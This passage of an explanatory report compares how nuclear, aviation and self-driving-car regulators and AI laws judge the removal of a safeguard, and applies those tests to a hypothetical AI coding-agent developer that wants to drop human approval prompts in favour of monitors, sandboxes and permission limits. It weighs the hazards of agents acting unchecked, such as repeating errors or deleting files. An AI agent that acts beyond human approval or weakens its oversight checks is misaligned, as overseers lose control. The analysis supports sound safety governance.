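If none of these criteria applies, the operator may go ahead without first asking the NRC. It must still write down its reasons and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. It must keep records of changes to the plant itself until the licence ends. Every criterion compares the plant with its own safety report, so whether other plants have the feature is irrelevant to all of them.

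The regulation doesn't define "minimal". NRC staff proposed that each change could increase an accident's calculated consequences by up to 10% of the gap between the plant's current value and the regulatory guideline. Suppose a plant calculates a dose of 15 rem and the guideline is 25 rem (invented figures). The first change could add 1 rem and the second 0.9, and after ten changes that each used the full allowance, the dose would be about 21.5 rem. The staff and the industry both agreed to the 10% figure, but in a 1999 letter the agency's safety advisers objected that it lacked sufficient justification.

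An amendment takes longer and is more public. Under the NRC's *License Amendment Review Procedures* (2020), the agency normally publishes a notice, accepts comments for 30 days and gives people at least 60 days to request a hearing. If it finds the change involves no significant hazard, it can approve the amendment before holding the hearing. Under the regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw, the Commission is to be "particularly sensitive" to requests with irreversible consequences.

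### What another plant's approval is worth

An operator may point out that the NRC has already approved the same change elsewhere. *License Amendment Request (LAR) Guidelines* (2010), published by the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, states that "precedent, by itself, does not demonstrate the acceptability of a proposed amendment." The application must contain enough detail for NRC staff to reach their own conclusion.

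The association also counts an earlier case as precedent only if the NRC made a conscious licensing decision about it. A practice that has spread from plant to plant without review does not qualify. By that standard, the decision of four AI companies to stop asking for human approval is not precedent either.

In the NRC's own procedures, precedent is mainly a way to save time. According to the procedures, operators often discuss precedent in their applications, although no regulation requires them to. If there is enough precedent, the project manager may do the technical review without passing it to a specialist. Looking up who handled an earlier case also helps the manager decide which specialists to involve.

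Before citing another plant, the operator has to evaluate every difference that could affect the comparison. The Nuclear Energy Institute warns that the NRC may want a stronger justification if the second plant has smaller safety margins or larger uncertainties. The institute suggests calling the other operator to check the details, which would be unusual between competing AI companies. If the differences are extensive, it recommends reconsidering the citation, because explaining them all will probably slow the review.

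The operator must also analyse its own plant. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes the method for changes justified partly by estimates of risk. The guide isn't binding, but an operator that departs from it must give the NRC another adequate basis for approval. The operator must justify its choice of methods and data, and consider why each requirement was introduced. The analysis can draw on industry-wide data, for instance by the Bayesian pooling described earlier, but it must represent the plant as it was built and is actually run, including the effects of earlier changes.

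### Five principles and two limits

Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, a change should meet five principles:

1. It complies with current regulations, unless the operator is openly asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
5. The operator monitors the effects afterwards.

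The fourth principle has numerical limits for two outcomes. One is core damage, meaning severe damage to the reactor's fuel. The other is a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes quickly, before people nearby can take shelter or leave. The limits come from safety goals under which a plant should add no more than 0.1% to certain other risks that the public faces. In events per million reactor-years, they are:

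| Added core damage | Added large early releases | How the NRC responds |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Less than 0.1 | Considers the request, usually without needing a figure for the plant's total risk |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 100 for core damage and 10 for releases |
| More than 10 | More than 1 | Would not normally consider it |

A request has to satisfy both sets of limits. A fleet of 100 reactors at the highest permitted total would average one case of core damage every 100 years. If each reactor then used the largest increase the NRC would normally consider, the fleet would average one more case every 1,000 years.

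An invented example shows how the limits work. A plant has two electric pumps that cool the reactor in an emergency, and a diesel pump in case both fail. Its operator wants to remove the diesel pump. The emergency occurs once in 50 years, both electric pumps fail in one of every 2,000 emergencies, and the diesel pump fails one time in ten. The one-in-2,000 figure includes common-cause failures, such as a maintenance error that disables both electric pumps.

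With the diesel pump, this sequence damages the core once per million reactor-years (0.02 × 0.0005 × 0.1). Without the pump, it does so ten times. Removing the pump therefore adds nine core-damage accidents per million reactor-years and, if 5% of them cause a large early release, 0.45 such releases. If the plant's totals were 40 core-damage accidents and 3 large early releases before the change, they would rise to 49 and 3.45. The request would pass both numerical tests, but it would be close enough to a boundary that the NRC would review it more intensively.

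Suppose a second plant has identical pumps but has an emergency once every 40 years, because its local power grid is less reliable. Removing the diesel pump there would add about 11 cases of core damage per million reactor-years, which is more than the NRC would normally consider. The first plant's approval would be a precedent, and the second plant's engineers could correctly copy everything in its application except the frequency of emergencies.

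Even the first plant might fail on defence in depth. The diesel pump is the only one that works without electricity, and the NRC asks operators to preserve the diversity of back-ups as well as their number. If the operator offered to train staff to connect a portable pump instead, it would have to show that it was not relying too much on people, because the NRC prefers engineered systems to procedures. For the coding agent, the same preference would favour replacing human approval with a sandbox over the reverse.

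Operators can combine several changes in one request, so that a safety improvement in one area offsets a reduction in another, but the NRC restricts these trades. An operator may not offset a higher risk from a fairly likely event, such as a ruptured tube, with a lower risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. Under the same rule, an AI developer could not justify an increase in deleted files by pointing to better protection against a rare attack.

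The NRC considered a more generous policy, under which operators could have dropped any measure that was not needed for adequate protection and that either did little to reduce risk or cost more than it was worth. It rejected this policy because the estimates were uncertain and new safety problems kept emerging even in a mature industry. Defence in depth is meant to cover failures that nobody has thought of and so are missing from every risk model. This reasoning seems at least as strong for AI agents, because developers have had far less time to discover how these agents fail.

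### The hydrogen recombiners

In September 2003 the NRC removed a long-standing requirement for hydrogen recombiners from 10 CFR 50.44, its rule on combustible gas. A recombiner slowly combines hydrogen inside the containment building with oxygen to form water, so that the gas does not build up and burn. The requirement dealt with a design-basis accident, one that a plant's designers must plan for, in which hydrogen would accumulate gradually.

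The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 showed that the old rule had addressed the less dangerous case. Overheated fuel reacted with steam and produced hydrogen much faster than the rule had assumed, and the gas burned inside the containment building. After further research on severe accidents, including a risk study of five plants, the NRC concluded that hydrogen from a design-basis accident would not cause the containment to fail early. Hydrogen from a severe accident could, but the accident would produce too much of it too quickly for the recombiners to help.

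The recombiners therefore did almost nothing to reduce the risk that mattered. The NRC continued to require measures that did reduce it. Some containments vulnerable to hydrogen had to be filled with inert gas, and others needed igniters, which burn off hydrogen before it reaches a dangerous concentration.

Plants whose technical specifications mentioned recombiners still needed licence amendments. An industry group wrote a standard change, known as TSTF-447, and the NRC published a model application and safety evaluation for it. An operator could adopt these without repeating the research, but had to confirm that the NRC's evaluation applied to its plant and that the plant had hydrogen monitors capable of diagnosing a severe accident. It also had to commit to keeping the monitors. Operators of plants with inert containments had a similar duty for oxygen monitors.

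Within a few years many plants had dropped the same safeguard. The justification was a physical argument about hydrogen, which the NRC had published and anyone could check, although each plant could truthfully have cited the others. The Nuclear Energy Institute treats standard changes of this kind as part of the technical case, not as precedent. An AI developer could likewise publish the tests that support removing a safeguard and the conditions under which they apply, so that others could check whether their own products meet those conditions.

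### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. Several of the resulting rules make it easier to change a plant or reuse work done elsewhere, but none makes common practice a sufficient reason to do either.

The most relevant provision is still a proposal. In July 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed an optional way for operators to pass two of the screening criteria in 10 CFR 50.59, which cover accident frequency and the likelihood of malfunctions. Operators could use calculated changes in core damage and large early releases to show that any increase in either was no more than minimal. The NRC would need to have already accepted the plant's risk model for an earlier application, and the change would have to preserve defence in depth and safety margins. The remaining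 criteria would still apply, so a removal that made a new type of accident possible would need a licence amendment, however small the calculated changes were.

The same proposal would let operators change some methods of analysis without first asking the NRC, if the agency has approved their process for checking that such methods are credible. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the Commission to consider a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

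Other changes are final. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes a voluntary licensing route, adopted in March, that makes risk assessment central to decisions it had mostly just supplemented. In October the NRC finished a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences use test data from government demonstration reactors. An official introducing the plan in April promised to "build on that work, not repeat it", according to the NRC. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that applicants must still identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

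The NRC says it will still review each application independently. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, doubted this during the consultation, partly because some government data may be classified. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency has been losing staff, and that a commissioner told Congress in May that the most experienced people were leaving. These staff losses may weaken reviews more than the wording of the rule does, because reviewers with less experience or time will find it harder to notice a difference that the applicant has missed.

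Outsiders will also have less opportunity to object. A rule covering cases announced from 3 December 2026 sends disputes over amendments based on approved standard changes to the fastest of three hearing tracks, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Another rule, due to take effect in February 2027 unless it attracts significant objections, narrows the role of the agency's safety advisory committee, which questioned the 10% figure in 1999. The rule deletes language that allowed the NRC to refer licence amendments to the committee, as The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) explains, although the Commission can still ask for a particular review.

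The NRC also proposed in July to delete the principle that radiation doses should be kept as low as reasonably achievable, even when they are already below the legal limits. Officials told reporters that decades of experience had shown that the principle caused excessive caution at very low doses. They would rely on explicit numerical limits instead.

### Good practice and "reverse ALARP" in Britain

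British law applies a similar principle to workplace risks generally. Employers must reduce risk to a level that is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They may leave out a protective measure only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Office for Nuclear Regulation enforces this duty on nuclear sites.

Inspectors usually start from relevant good practice, meaning standards that the regulator has accepted and that fit the case. As with HSE's workplace rule, discussed earlier, an industry habit does not qualify automatically. Companies may share a habit because it works, because it is cheap, or because it has not yet caused an accident at any of them. The number of companies that share it doesn't show which explanation is right. The standard must also suit the particular site, since one that is good enough for one plant may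 be inadequate at another with more people living nearby.

Companies sometimes try to use the cost test in reverse, arguing that they may remove an existing measure because it now costs grossly more than it is worth. British regulators call this "reverse ALARP" and reject it or accept it only in narrow circumstances. In the withdrawn note to inspectors mentioned earlier, HSE looked for a change in the hazard itself.

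There are good reasons for this asymmetry. A company that drops a measure it has already bought and installed saves only the cost of keeping it, which is often a small part of the original price. The estimate of benefit is uncertain and comes from the party that wants the saving. A cost calculation also cannot justify less protection than good practice provides, because companies could then use it to weaken any standard they found expensive.

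The strict rule can also require a careful company to keep a measure that nobody would make a newcomer install, which may discourage companies from trying new protections. Letting companies remove a measure when the facts about the hazard have changed reduces this problem but does not solve it.

The coding agent is a harder case than most because human approval takes so much of customers' time. Suppose an hour of a customer's time is worth £30 and a serious incident costs £1 million. In the 48 million sessions without database access, approval prompts take about 667,000 hours a year, worth £20 million, and prevent 0.6 incidents, or about £33 million per incident prevented. In the two million sessions with database access, they take about 28,000 hours, worth £830,000, and prevent 2.4 incidents, or roughly £350,000 each.

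On these figures, approval is worth keeping for databases, but elsewhere it costs 33 times its benefit. A British regulator applying its nuclear or industrial approach would not accept that ratio alone as a reason to drop approval. It would ask whether approval is relevant good practice for such agents, and what has changed since the developer introduced it. The developer could answer that it has installed a monitor, restricted permissions and tested both, which is a better argument than the cost of the prompts.

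### Applying the nuclear tests to AI

OpenAI conceded in its training guidelines that the rigour of nuclear power is hard to match. The NRC's numerical limits are the hardest part to borrow. They depend on models of reactor failure that the agency and the industry have developed over decades, and on agreement about which outcome to count. Neither the target in the worked AI safety case discussed earlier nor the developer's own limits have such a foundation.

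Another obstacle is that AI models change quickly. A nuclear operator compares each change with a safety report on a plant that may run for decades. In the earlier example, each rival went through four models over the course of the two million sessions, so a safety report on the first model would have been out of date before most of the sessions took place. The developer also has less data. A nuclear operator can look up failure rates for a common type of pump, but the developer has only what its rivals choose to disclose.

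The screening questions in 10 CFR 50.59 are easier to apply to AI development, because several of them need no probabilities. The developer can ask whether removing approval makes a new kind of accident possible. The developer's own list of hazards shows that it does, because without the pauses an agent could repeat one error many times before anyone noticed. The speed limit in the safety case addresses this hazard, so the developer should put the limit in place and test it before removing the prompts.

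The plan would still fail the test on frequency. Dropping approval in the 48 million sessions raises the expected total from 2.0 to 2.6 incidents a year, and a 30% increase is hard to call minimal, although it is within the developer's limits. A nuclear operator in this position would have to apply for an amendment and wait for a decision. The AI developer has no equivalent regulator for a change of this kind, so it will be approving its own request unless it gives an independent reviewer the power to refuse.

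## How regulators judged removing an engine, a pilot and a safety driver

Transport regulators have handled requests much like the coding agent developer's, from companies that could all point to a good record somewhere else. Airlines wanted to cross oceans on two engines instead of three or four, and regulators agreed under strict conditions. Aircraft makers want one pilot to fly while the other sleeps, and regulators have not agreed. Car companies wanted to take the safety driver out of self-driving cars, and California gave permission to some of them but later withdrew it from one.

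### Crossing oceans on two engines

A two-engine aircraft that loses an engine over the ocean has only one left to reach land. From 1953, American rules kept such aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at the speed they could fly on one engine. As engines became more reliable, airlines asked to fly further out, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave them this permission, known as ETOPS, in steps. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) lists limits of 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, and it allowed even longer routes.

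The FAA first approves a particular combination of aircraft and engine. Normally the combination must have run for at least 250,000 engine-hours with all the airlines in the world that fly it, and the FAA looks at how often an engine shut down in flight. The design standard, the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, sets stricter limits for longer diversions. The airline then needs its own approval, usually based on its own experience:

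| Longest diversion | Most shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Experience the airline normally needs |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05, with fixes that would bring it down to 0.02 | A year with that aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | A year at 120 minutes |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | Approval for 180 minutes, and for the most remote routes two years at 180 or more, including one at 240 |

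An applicant can therefore use a record that other companies gathered, but it must cover the same aircraft with the same engines. Experience with a different aircraft can replace some of the 250,000 hours, provided the candidate aircraft's own hours still make up a significant portion.

Engine shutdowns are useful to count because they are fairly common and usually survivable. At the 180-minute limit, 250,000 engine-hours would produce about five of them. Regulators can then use the shutdown rate to calculate how often a plane would lose both engines, which is much rarer. On an eight-hour flight the two engines run for a total of 16 hours, so one of them shuts down on about one flight in 3,100. If the other then has to run alone for three hours, it fails 0.006% of the time. Both engines would therefore fail on about one flight in 52 million, or once in about 140 years at the 1,000 ETOPS flights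 a day that airlines worldwide had reached by 2004. At a shutdown rate of 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours, the figure would be one flight in 8 million. This simplified version of the FAA's reasoning assumes that the engines fail independently.

A rate based on only five shutdowns is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.006 to 0.047 per 1,000 hours, so the true rate could be more than twice the limit. The FAA therefore has good reason to keep monitoring the world fleet after approval, as it does.

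Airlines also had to replace what the extra engines had provided. A third engine drives another generator, for example, so an ETOPS aircraft needs at least three independent sources of electrical power. Because the flight to safety is longer, the cargo hold's fire suppression system must last for the whole diversion plus 15 minutes, and the aircraft must carry enough fuel to reach an airport after losing cabin pressure, when it has to fly lower and burns more.

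An aircraft's approval for these routes does not by itself allow an airline to fly them, and the aircraft's flight manual must say so. The FAA's guidance for airlines, *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), explains what else an airline must show. Its maintenance staff should avoid doing the same job on both engines during one visit, because a mechanic who makes a mistake on one may repeat it on the other. If they can't avoid it, separate technicians should normally do the work, and someone must verify it before the aircraft flies far from land. FAA staff also watch the airline fly the proposed routes, and may require it to carry out a real diversion.

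An airline or manufacturer can sometimes do without the operating record. In 1994 the FAA set special conditions under which the new Boeing 777 could qualify for 180 minutes as soon as it entered service (FAA 2003). A manufacturer using this method must show that it has corrected the relevant faults of its earlier aircraft, and must fly diversions of the maximum length, some of them on one engine. Airlines can use a similar shortcut if they prove that each of their procedures works, and most later airline approvals have used it. Good analysis and testing can therefore make up for a short record, but every airline still has to show that its own maintenance and planning are good enough, however long the record at other airlines.

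### How the permission can shrink

An airline whose engine shutdown rate exceeds a trigger has 30 days to investigate and report to the FAA. For 180-minute approval, the trigger is 0.03 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours over the last 12 months. The FAA does not revoke an approval for a high rate alone, because one shutdown can distort a small airline's rate. Ten twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.014. A fleet ten times as large could have seven shutdowns and still be below 0.01. If the FAA finds a common cause in how the airline works, it can shorten the permitted diversion time or withdraw the approval until the airline has fixed the problem.

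A fault in the engine itself affects every airline that uses that engine. In April 2018, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* restricted Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines. In certain conditions, high thrust made some compressor blades vibrate, which could crack them. When one engine fails, pilots normally raise the other to its maximum continuous thrust, and on an ETOPS diversion they may keep it there for hours. The failure of one engine therefore made the other more likely to fail, contrary to the assumption that engines fail independently.

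Years of ordinary flights would have provided little evidence of this danger, because engines rarely spend hours at that thrust unless the other one has failed. According to AIN's news report *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018), the FAA cut the limit for these aircraft from 330 minutes to 140. It acted without waiting for public comments and gave airlines three days to change their manuals. The following January, the FAA (2019) restricted 787-8s with other versions of the engine.

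### The argument from 35 years of experience

When the FAA proposed extending some ETOPS rules to aircraft with three and four engines, their operators and manufacturers argued from industry practice, saying that 35 years of experience showed the rules to be unnecessary.

The FAA accepted the argument as it applied to engine failure. It dropped its plan to impose the ETOPS maintenance programme on these aircraft because modern engines were reliable and the aircraft had spare engines. It also exempted all-cargo flights from most of the rule because it could not justify the cost.

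It rejected the argument for other hazards, because the conditions of flight had changed. Airlines were flying more often over the Arctic and other remote areas, while the U.S. military had abandoned diversion airports in the Aleutians and the Pacific. Fires, medical emergencies and loss of cabin pressure can also force an aircraft to land, regardless of how many engines it has. In one manufacturer's sample, 33 of 73 losses of cabin pressure during cruise happened on aircraft with more than two engines.

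Boeing studied a modern four-engine aircraft carrying normal fuel reserves on a 16-hour flight. If it lost cabin pressure between about 7 and 12.5 hours after take-off, it would not have enough fuel to reach either its destination or the airport it had left. Airlines had flown such aircraft for decades without a rule requiring them to plan for this, but mostly on routes with an airport nearby.

ETOPS also made engines more reliable. Before 1985 the FAA thought 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours was the best the industry could achieve, but by 2007 the rate was 0.01 or lower. The FAA credits better designs and aggressive maintenance, which manufacturers and airlines used to keep the fleet's shutdown rate below the ETOPS limits. If the FAA had just abolished the 60-minute rule because jets had a good record, manufacturers and airlines would have had less reason to make these improvements.

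### One pilot awake in the cockpit

Large passenger aircraft in Europe need two pilots. Manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, which would reduce the number of pilots needed on long-haul flights. EASA required this to be at least as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

EASA commissioned a study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). The researchers first described how two pilots manage a flight today, including emergencies, and then worked out what would change if one was asleep. They used earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments. The experiment in an Airbus A320 simulator concentrated on fatigue, boredom and grogginess after sleep, and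 the one in an A350 simulator covered normal flight and equipment failures.

The study left five areas of concern:

- detecting that the only pilot awake has become incapacitated
- fatigue and drowsiness
- sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking
- the loss of cross-checks between two pilots
- physical needs, such as toilet breaks

The short naps pilots already take in their seats are a limited precedent for the proposed rest periods. European guidance limits a nap to 45 minutes and keeps the pilot away from the controls for another 20. The proposed periods would last 120 to 150 minutes, not counting recovery time, and a pilot who has slept that long needs a fuller briefing. When a problem in the simulator ended the rest early, crews found it hard to work as a team again. Most participants in the failure experiment also had difficulty keeping to the recovery period, and some thought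 a fixed period unrealistic. The fatigue experiment found no effect of grogginess on crew performance after an interrupted rest, although earlier research suggests allowing up to 35 minutes for it to wear off.

Manufacturers had not given Rutten and colleagues details of the systems meant to support handovers between the pilots, so the researchers could not estimate how well they would solve these problems. An AI developer that removes human approval and promises a better monitor puts its reviewers in the same position.

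In 2025 EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This is weaker than a finding that one pilot is dangerous, but it was enough to stop the plan because those who wanted the change had to show that it would be as safe. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), EASA had already said in January that cockpits would have to change first.

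EASA has redirected its work on new rules to advanced cockpit technology for flights with two pilots. It may reconsider letting one pilot fly alone if the technology works well on those flights. If a system for detecting an unconscious pilot fails there, another pilot is still awake in the cockpit. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 EASA was moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation. Those requirements could help to establish whether such systems work, but they would not in themselves permit one pilot to fly alone.

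The FAA allowed single pilots to fly some small jets designed for two, but on 28 September 2026 it said it would issue no more exemptions and would rescind those that remained. The exemption had lasted 40 years and covered certain Cessna Citation 500-series jets, with about 1,250 aircraft affected, according to Comoglio (2026) in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*.

*FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the FAA's reasons. Over 18 years, the exempted jets flown by one pilot had accidents at about twice the rate of single-pilot Citations certified under different rules. Because the rates differed this much between two groups that both flew with one pilot, a good record in the second group would have been a poor argument for removing the co-pilot in the first.

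The comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the aircraft. The exemption depended on special training and checks to make up for the missing pilot, but many of those involved had not met its conditions. The FAA found incomplete records, training on the wrong kind of device and falsified checks. Of 14 exemption holders in one category, 13 had lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended. The FAA began its in-depth review only in 2024.

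### Driverless cars

California issues permits for self-driving cars company by company. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering the cars to the public. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. To test without a driver, a company must certify that it has tried the cars in controlled conditions like those they will operate in. It also needs a communication link between the car and remote staff, and a plan for dealing with police and fire crews.

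In August 2023 Waymo and Cruise, the robotaxi companies owned by Alphabet and General Motors, won permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Cruise had driven about five million driverless miles by that autumn. Over the first million, it reported fewer than half as many collisions as it estimated human drivers would have had in similar conditions.

On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A safety driver would probably have realised that she was under the car. Having fewer collisions than a human driver did not mean that the software could do everything a human does after one.

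The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. In 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash. Waymo kept its permits because the DMV had approved it separately.

Waymo has by far the longest driverless record of the three. By the end of September 2025, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver. The company reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than it estimated for human drivers in the same areas, and about 80% fewer with any injury. This record is strong evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths, because 127 million miles is less than half the 275 million miles without a death in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

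Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the car to monitor it. In January 2026 it started giving some rides without a monitor. Texas did not then require the kind of permit that California does. The news site Electrek counted 14 crashes through mid-January in Tesla's reports to federal regulators, over an estimated 800,000 miles.

The companies' figures are hard to compare because they count different things:

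| Company and period | Exposure | Incidents | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to July 2024 | 25.3 million miles, no driver | 9 claims for property damage and 2 for injury | Insurance claims for which Waymo was or might be liable |
| Cruise, first million driverless miles | 1 million miles, no driver | Fewer than half the human estimate | Collisions of any severity |
| Tesla, June 2025 to January 2026 | About 800,000 miles, with a monitor | 14 crashes | Crashes reported to federal regulators, whoever was at fault |

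Tesla's rate is 17.5 crashes per million miles and Waymo's is 0.4 claims per million miles, but many reported crashes never lead to a claim against the company. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which produced the claims figures, made a fairer comparison with human drivers, estimating that people driving the same 25.3 million miles would have caused 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims.

Tesla could not determine from any of these records how safe its cars would be without monitors. Its own cars had driven their 800,000 miles with monitors on board to prevent crashes, and Waymo's cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla's rely on cameras. Tesla needed miles from its own cars with nobody on board. By the rule of three, about 3.9 million such miles without an injury would show with 95% confidence that the cars injure people no more often than the national rate of 77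 per 100 million miles.

### What the accepted removals had in common

Twin-engine flights and Waymo's service in California both had a measured failure rate, something to do the work of the missing safeguard, approval for the particular operator, and a way back:

| | Twin-engine flights | Waymo in California |
|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | Engine shutdowns per hour, with a limit set by the FAA | Crashes and claims per mile, with no fixed limit |
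| Substitute | More reliable engines, a third power source and planned diversion airports | Driving software, remote staff and a plan for emergencies |
| Approval of the operator | Each airline, for each combination of aircraft and engine | Each company, for stated conditions |
| Way back | A shorter diversion limit, or none beyond 60 minutes | Suspension of driverless permits, with safety drivers still allowed |

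California's version is weaker on the first point because it relies more on the company's own account of its testing. The Cruise case shows the danger of this when a company is not frank. The proposal to fly with one pilot during the cruise phase failed mainly on the second point, because nobody could show that the substitutes would work.

The developer of the coding agent has a measured rate, substitutes and a way to restore the approval prompts within an hour, but it does not approve each operator, which here means each customer. The developer's tests cover the product, much as the FAA's first approval covers an aircraft and its engines, but each customer sets its own permissions and keeps its own backups. The developer could leave the prompts on until a customer has restored a project from backup and passed a short test with planted commands. It could then turn them back on for that customer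 alone if the results got worse.

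## How AI laws and the courts treat industry practice

In the transport cases, companies needed permission before they could do without an engine, a pilot or a safety driver. AI laws mostly let a developer weaken a safeguard without permission, but the developer must record or publish its reasons, which a regulator or court may examine later.

The new laws apply only to companies that make the most advanced models. If the developer of the coding agent had built it on another company's model, most of these laws would not apply, and ordinary negligence law would matter more. Suppose instead that the developer trains its own model and is large enough for all of these laws to apply.

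### Changing a safeguard under the EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice explains how to do this, and the European Commission accepts it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means.

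A signatory to the Code that relaxes its safety framework must record how and why in a changelog, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of approving it. Under the chapter that Samwald and colleagues drafted, if a deliberate change to a model materially undermines the developer's earlier reasons for accepting the risk, the developer must also complete a full reassessment before putting the changed model on the market. Removing a filter could be such a change even if the model's weights stay the same, because the Code treats a model with different safeguards as a different version.

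An approval prompt is part of the product, not the model, but the Code lists the level of human oversight among the possible sources of systemic risk. If the developer had relied on human approval when it judged the risk of major cyberattacks acceptable, dropping approval could require a reassessment, though deleted customer files alone would not require one.

Under the Code, a signatory may proceed only if the absolute level of each systemic risk, and of the overall risk, is acceptable. It decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept, and adds a safety margin for errors in its assessment and for safeguards that fail. Signatories have considerable freedom because they write their own criteria, but they must justify those criteria to the AI Office. The Code has no clause that lets a developer accept more risk because its rivals do. A company that used one of the competitor clauses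 described earlier would still have to show that its own model's risk was acceptable.

Competitors' conduct matters more when it supports caution. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, including a competitor's, can be a reason for a developer to reassess its own model, but a competitor's clean record does not excuse the developer from any safeguard.

The Code allows the two comparisons with other models described earlier. A signatory can use one to reduce testing and reporting, and the other to skip the security measures. A signatory that doesn't qualify for the security exemption may leave out a listed measure only if it substitutes something that achieves the same objective.

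### "Best practice" and "state of the art"

Three terms in the Code determine how much weight common practice carries:

| Term | Meaning in the Code | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | The methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as the best for assessing and reducing risk | One way to meet a duty to take "appropriate" measures |
| State of the art | The forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice | Safety frameworks, model evaluations and risk modelling |
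| Appropriate | Suitable and necessary, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer | Safety and security measures |

Other providers' practices can therefore help establish best practice, but not the state of the art. Even best practice means the methods that work best, so omitting a safeguard would not qualify merely because four companies omit it. The Code applies the looser term "appropriate" to safety measures such as filters. Under its opening principles, however, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a developer can conclusively rule out the systemic risk with something less advanced.

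Neither the Act nor the Code specifies who decides what counts as the state of the art. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) proposes that independent experts, not just the companies, validate it. To qualify, a measure would have to be feasible, proportionate to the risk and open to outside checks, and the AI Office would keep a register of qualifying measures. This would make it harder for companies to lower the standard by all doing less. Without such a process, a developer can present its own preferred method as the state of the art and wait for the AI Office to object.

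A regulator needs staff who can understand the evidence before it can object. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting asked for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

### State laws in the United States

California's law is mainly about disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer is large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, and the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

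Under California's SB 53, a developer can lawfully drop a safeguard if it first revises its framework to remove it, because the law sets no minimum level of protection. If the developer drops the safeguard while the framework still promises it, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation for failure to comply with the framework.

SB 53 doesn't define an adequate justification either. "Our competitors have stopped doing this" might be enough, if it is the real reason. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company could break it by claiming to have analysed its own system when it had only looked at its rivals' systems. A developer must also describe how it takes account of "industry-consensus best practices", but the law doesn't require it to adopt them.

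SB 53 limits the marginal argument in one respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that the public could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore use this exclusion if a dangerous instruction is already in a library book, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot.

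SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Most mishaps with a coding agent are far smaller, so a developer's framework under the law probably doesn't have to mention approval prompts. SB 53 also leaves duties under other laws in place, so complying with it would not protect the developer from claims under those laws.

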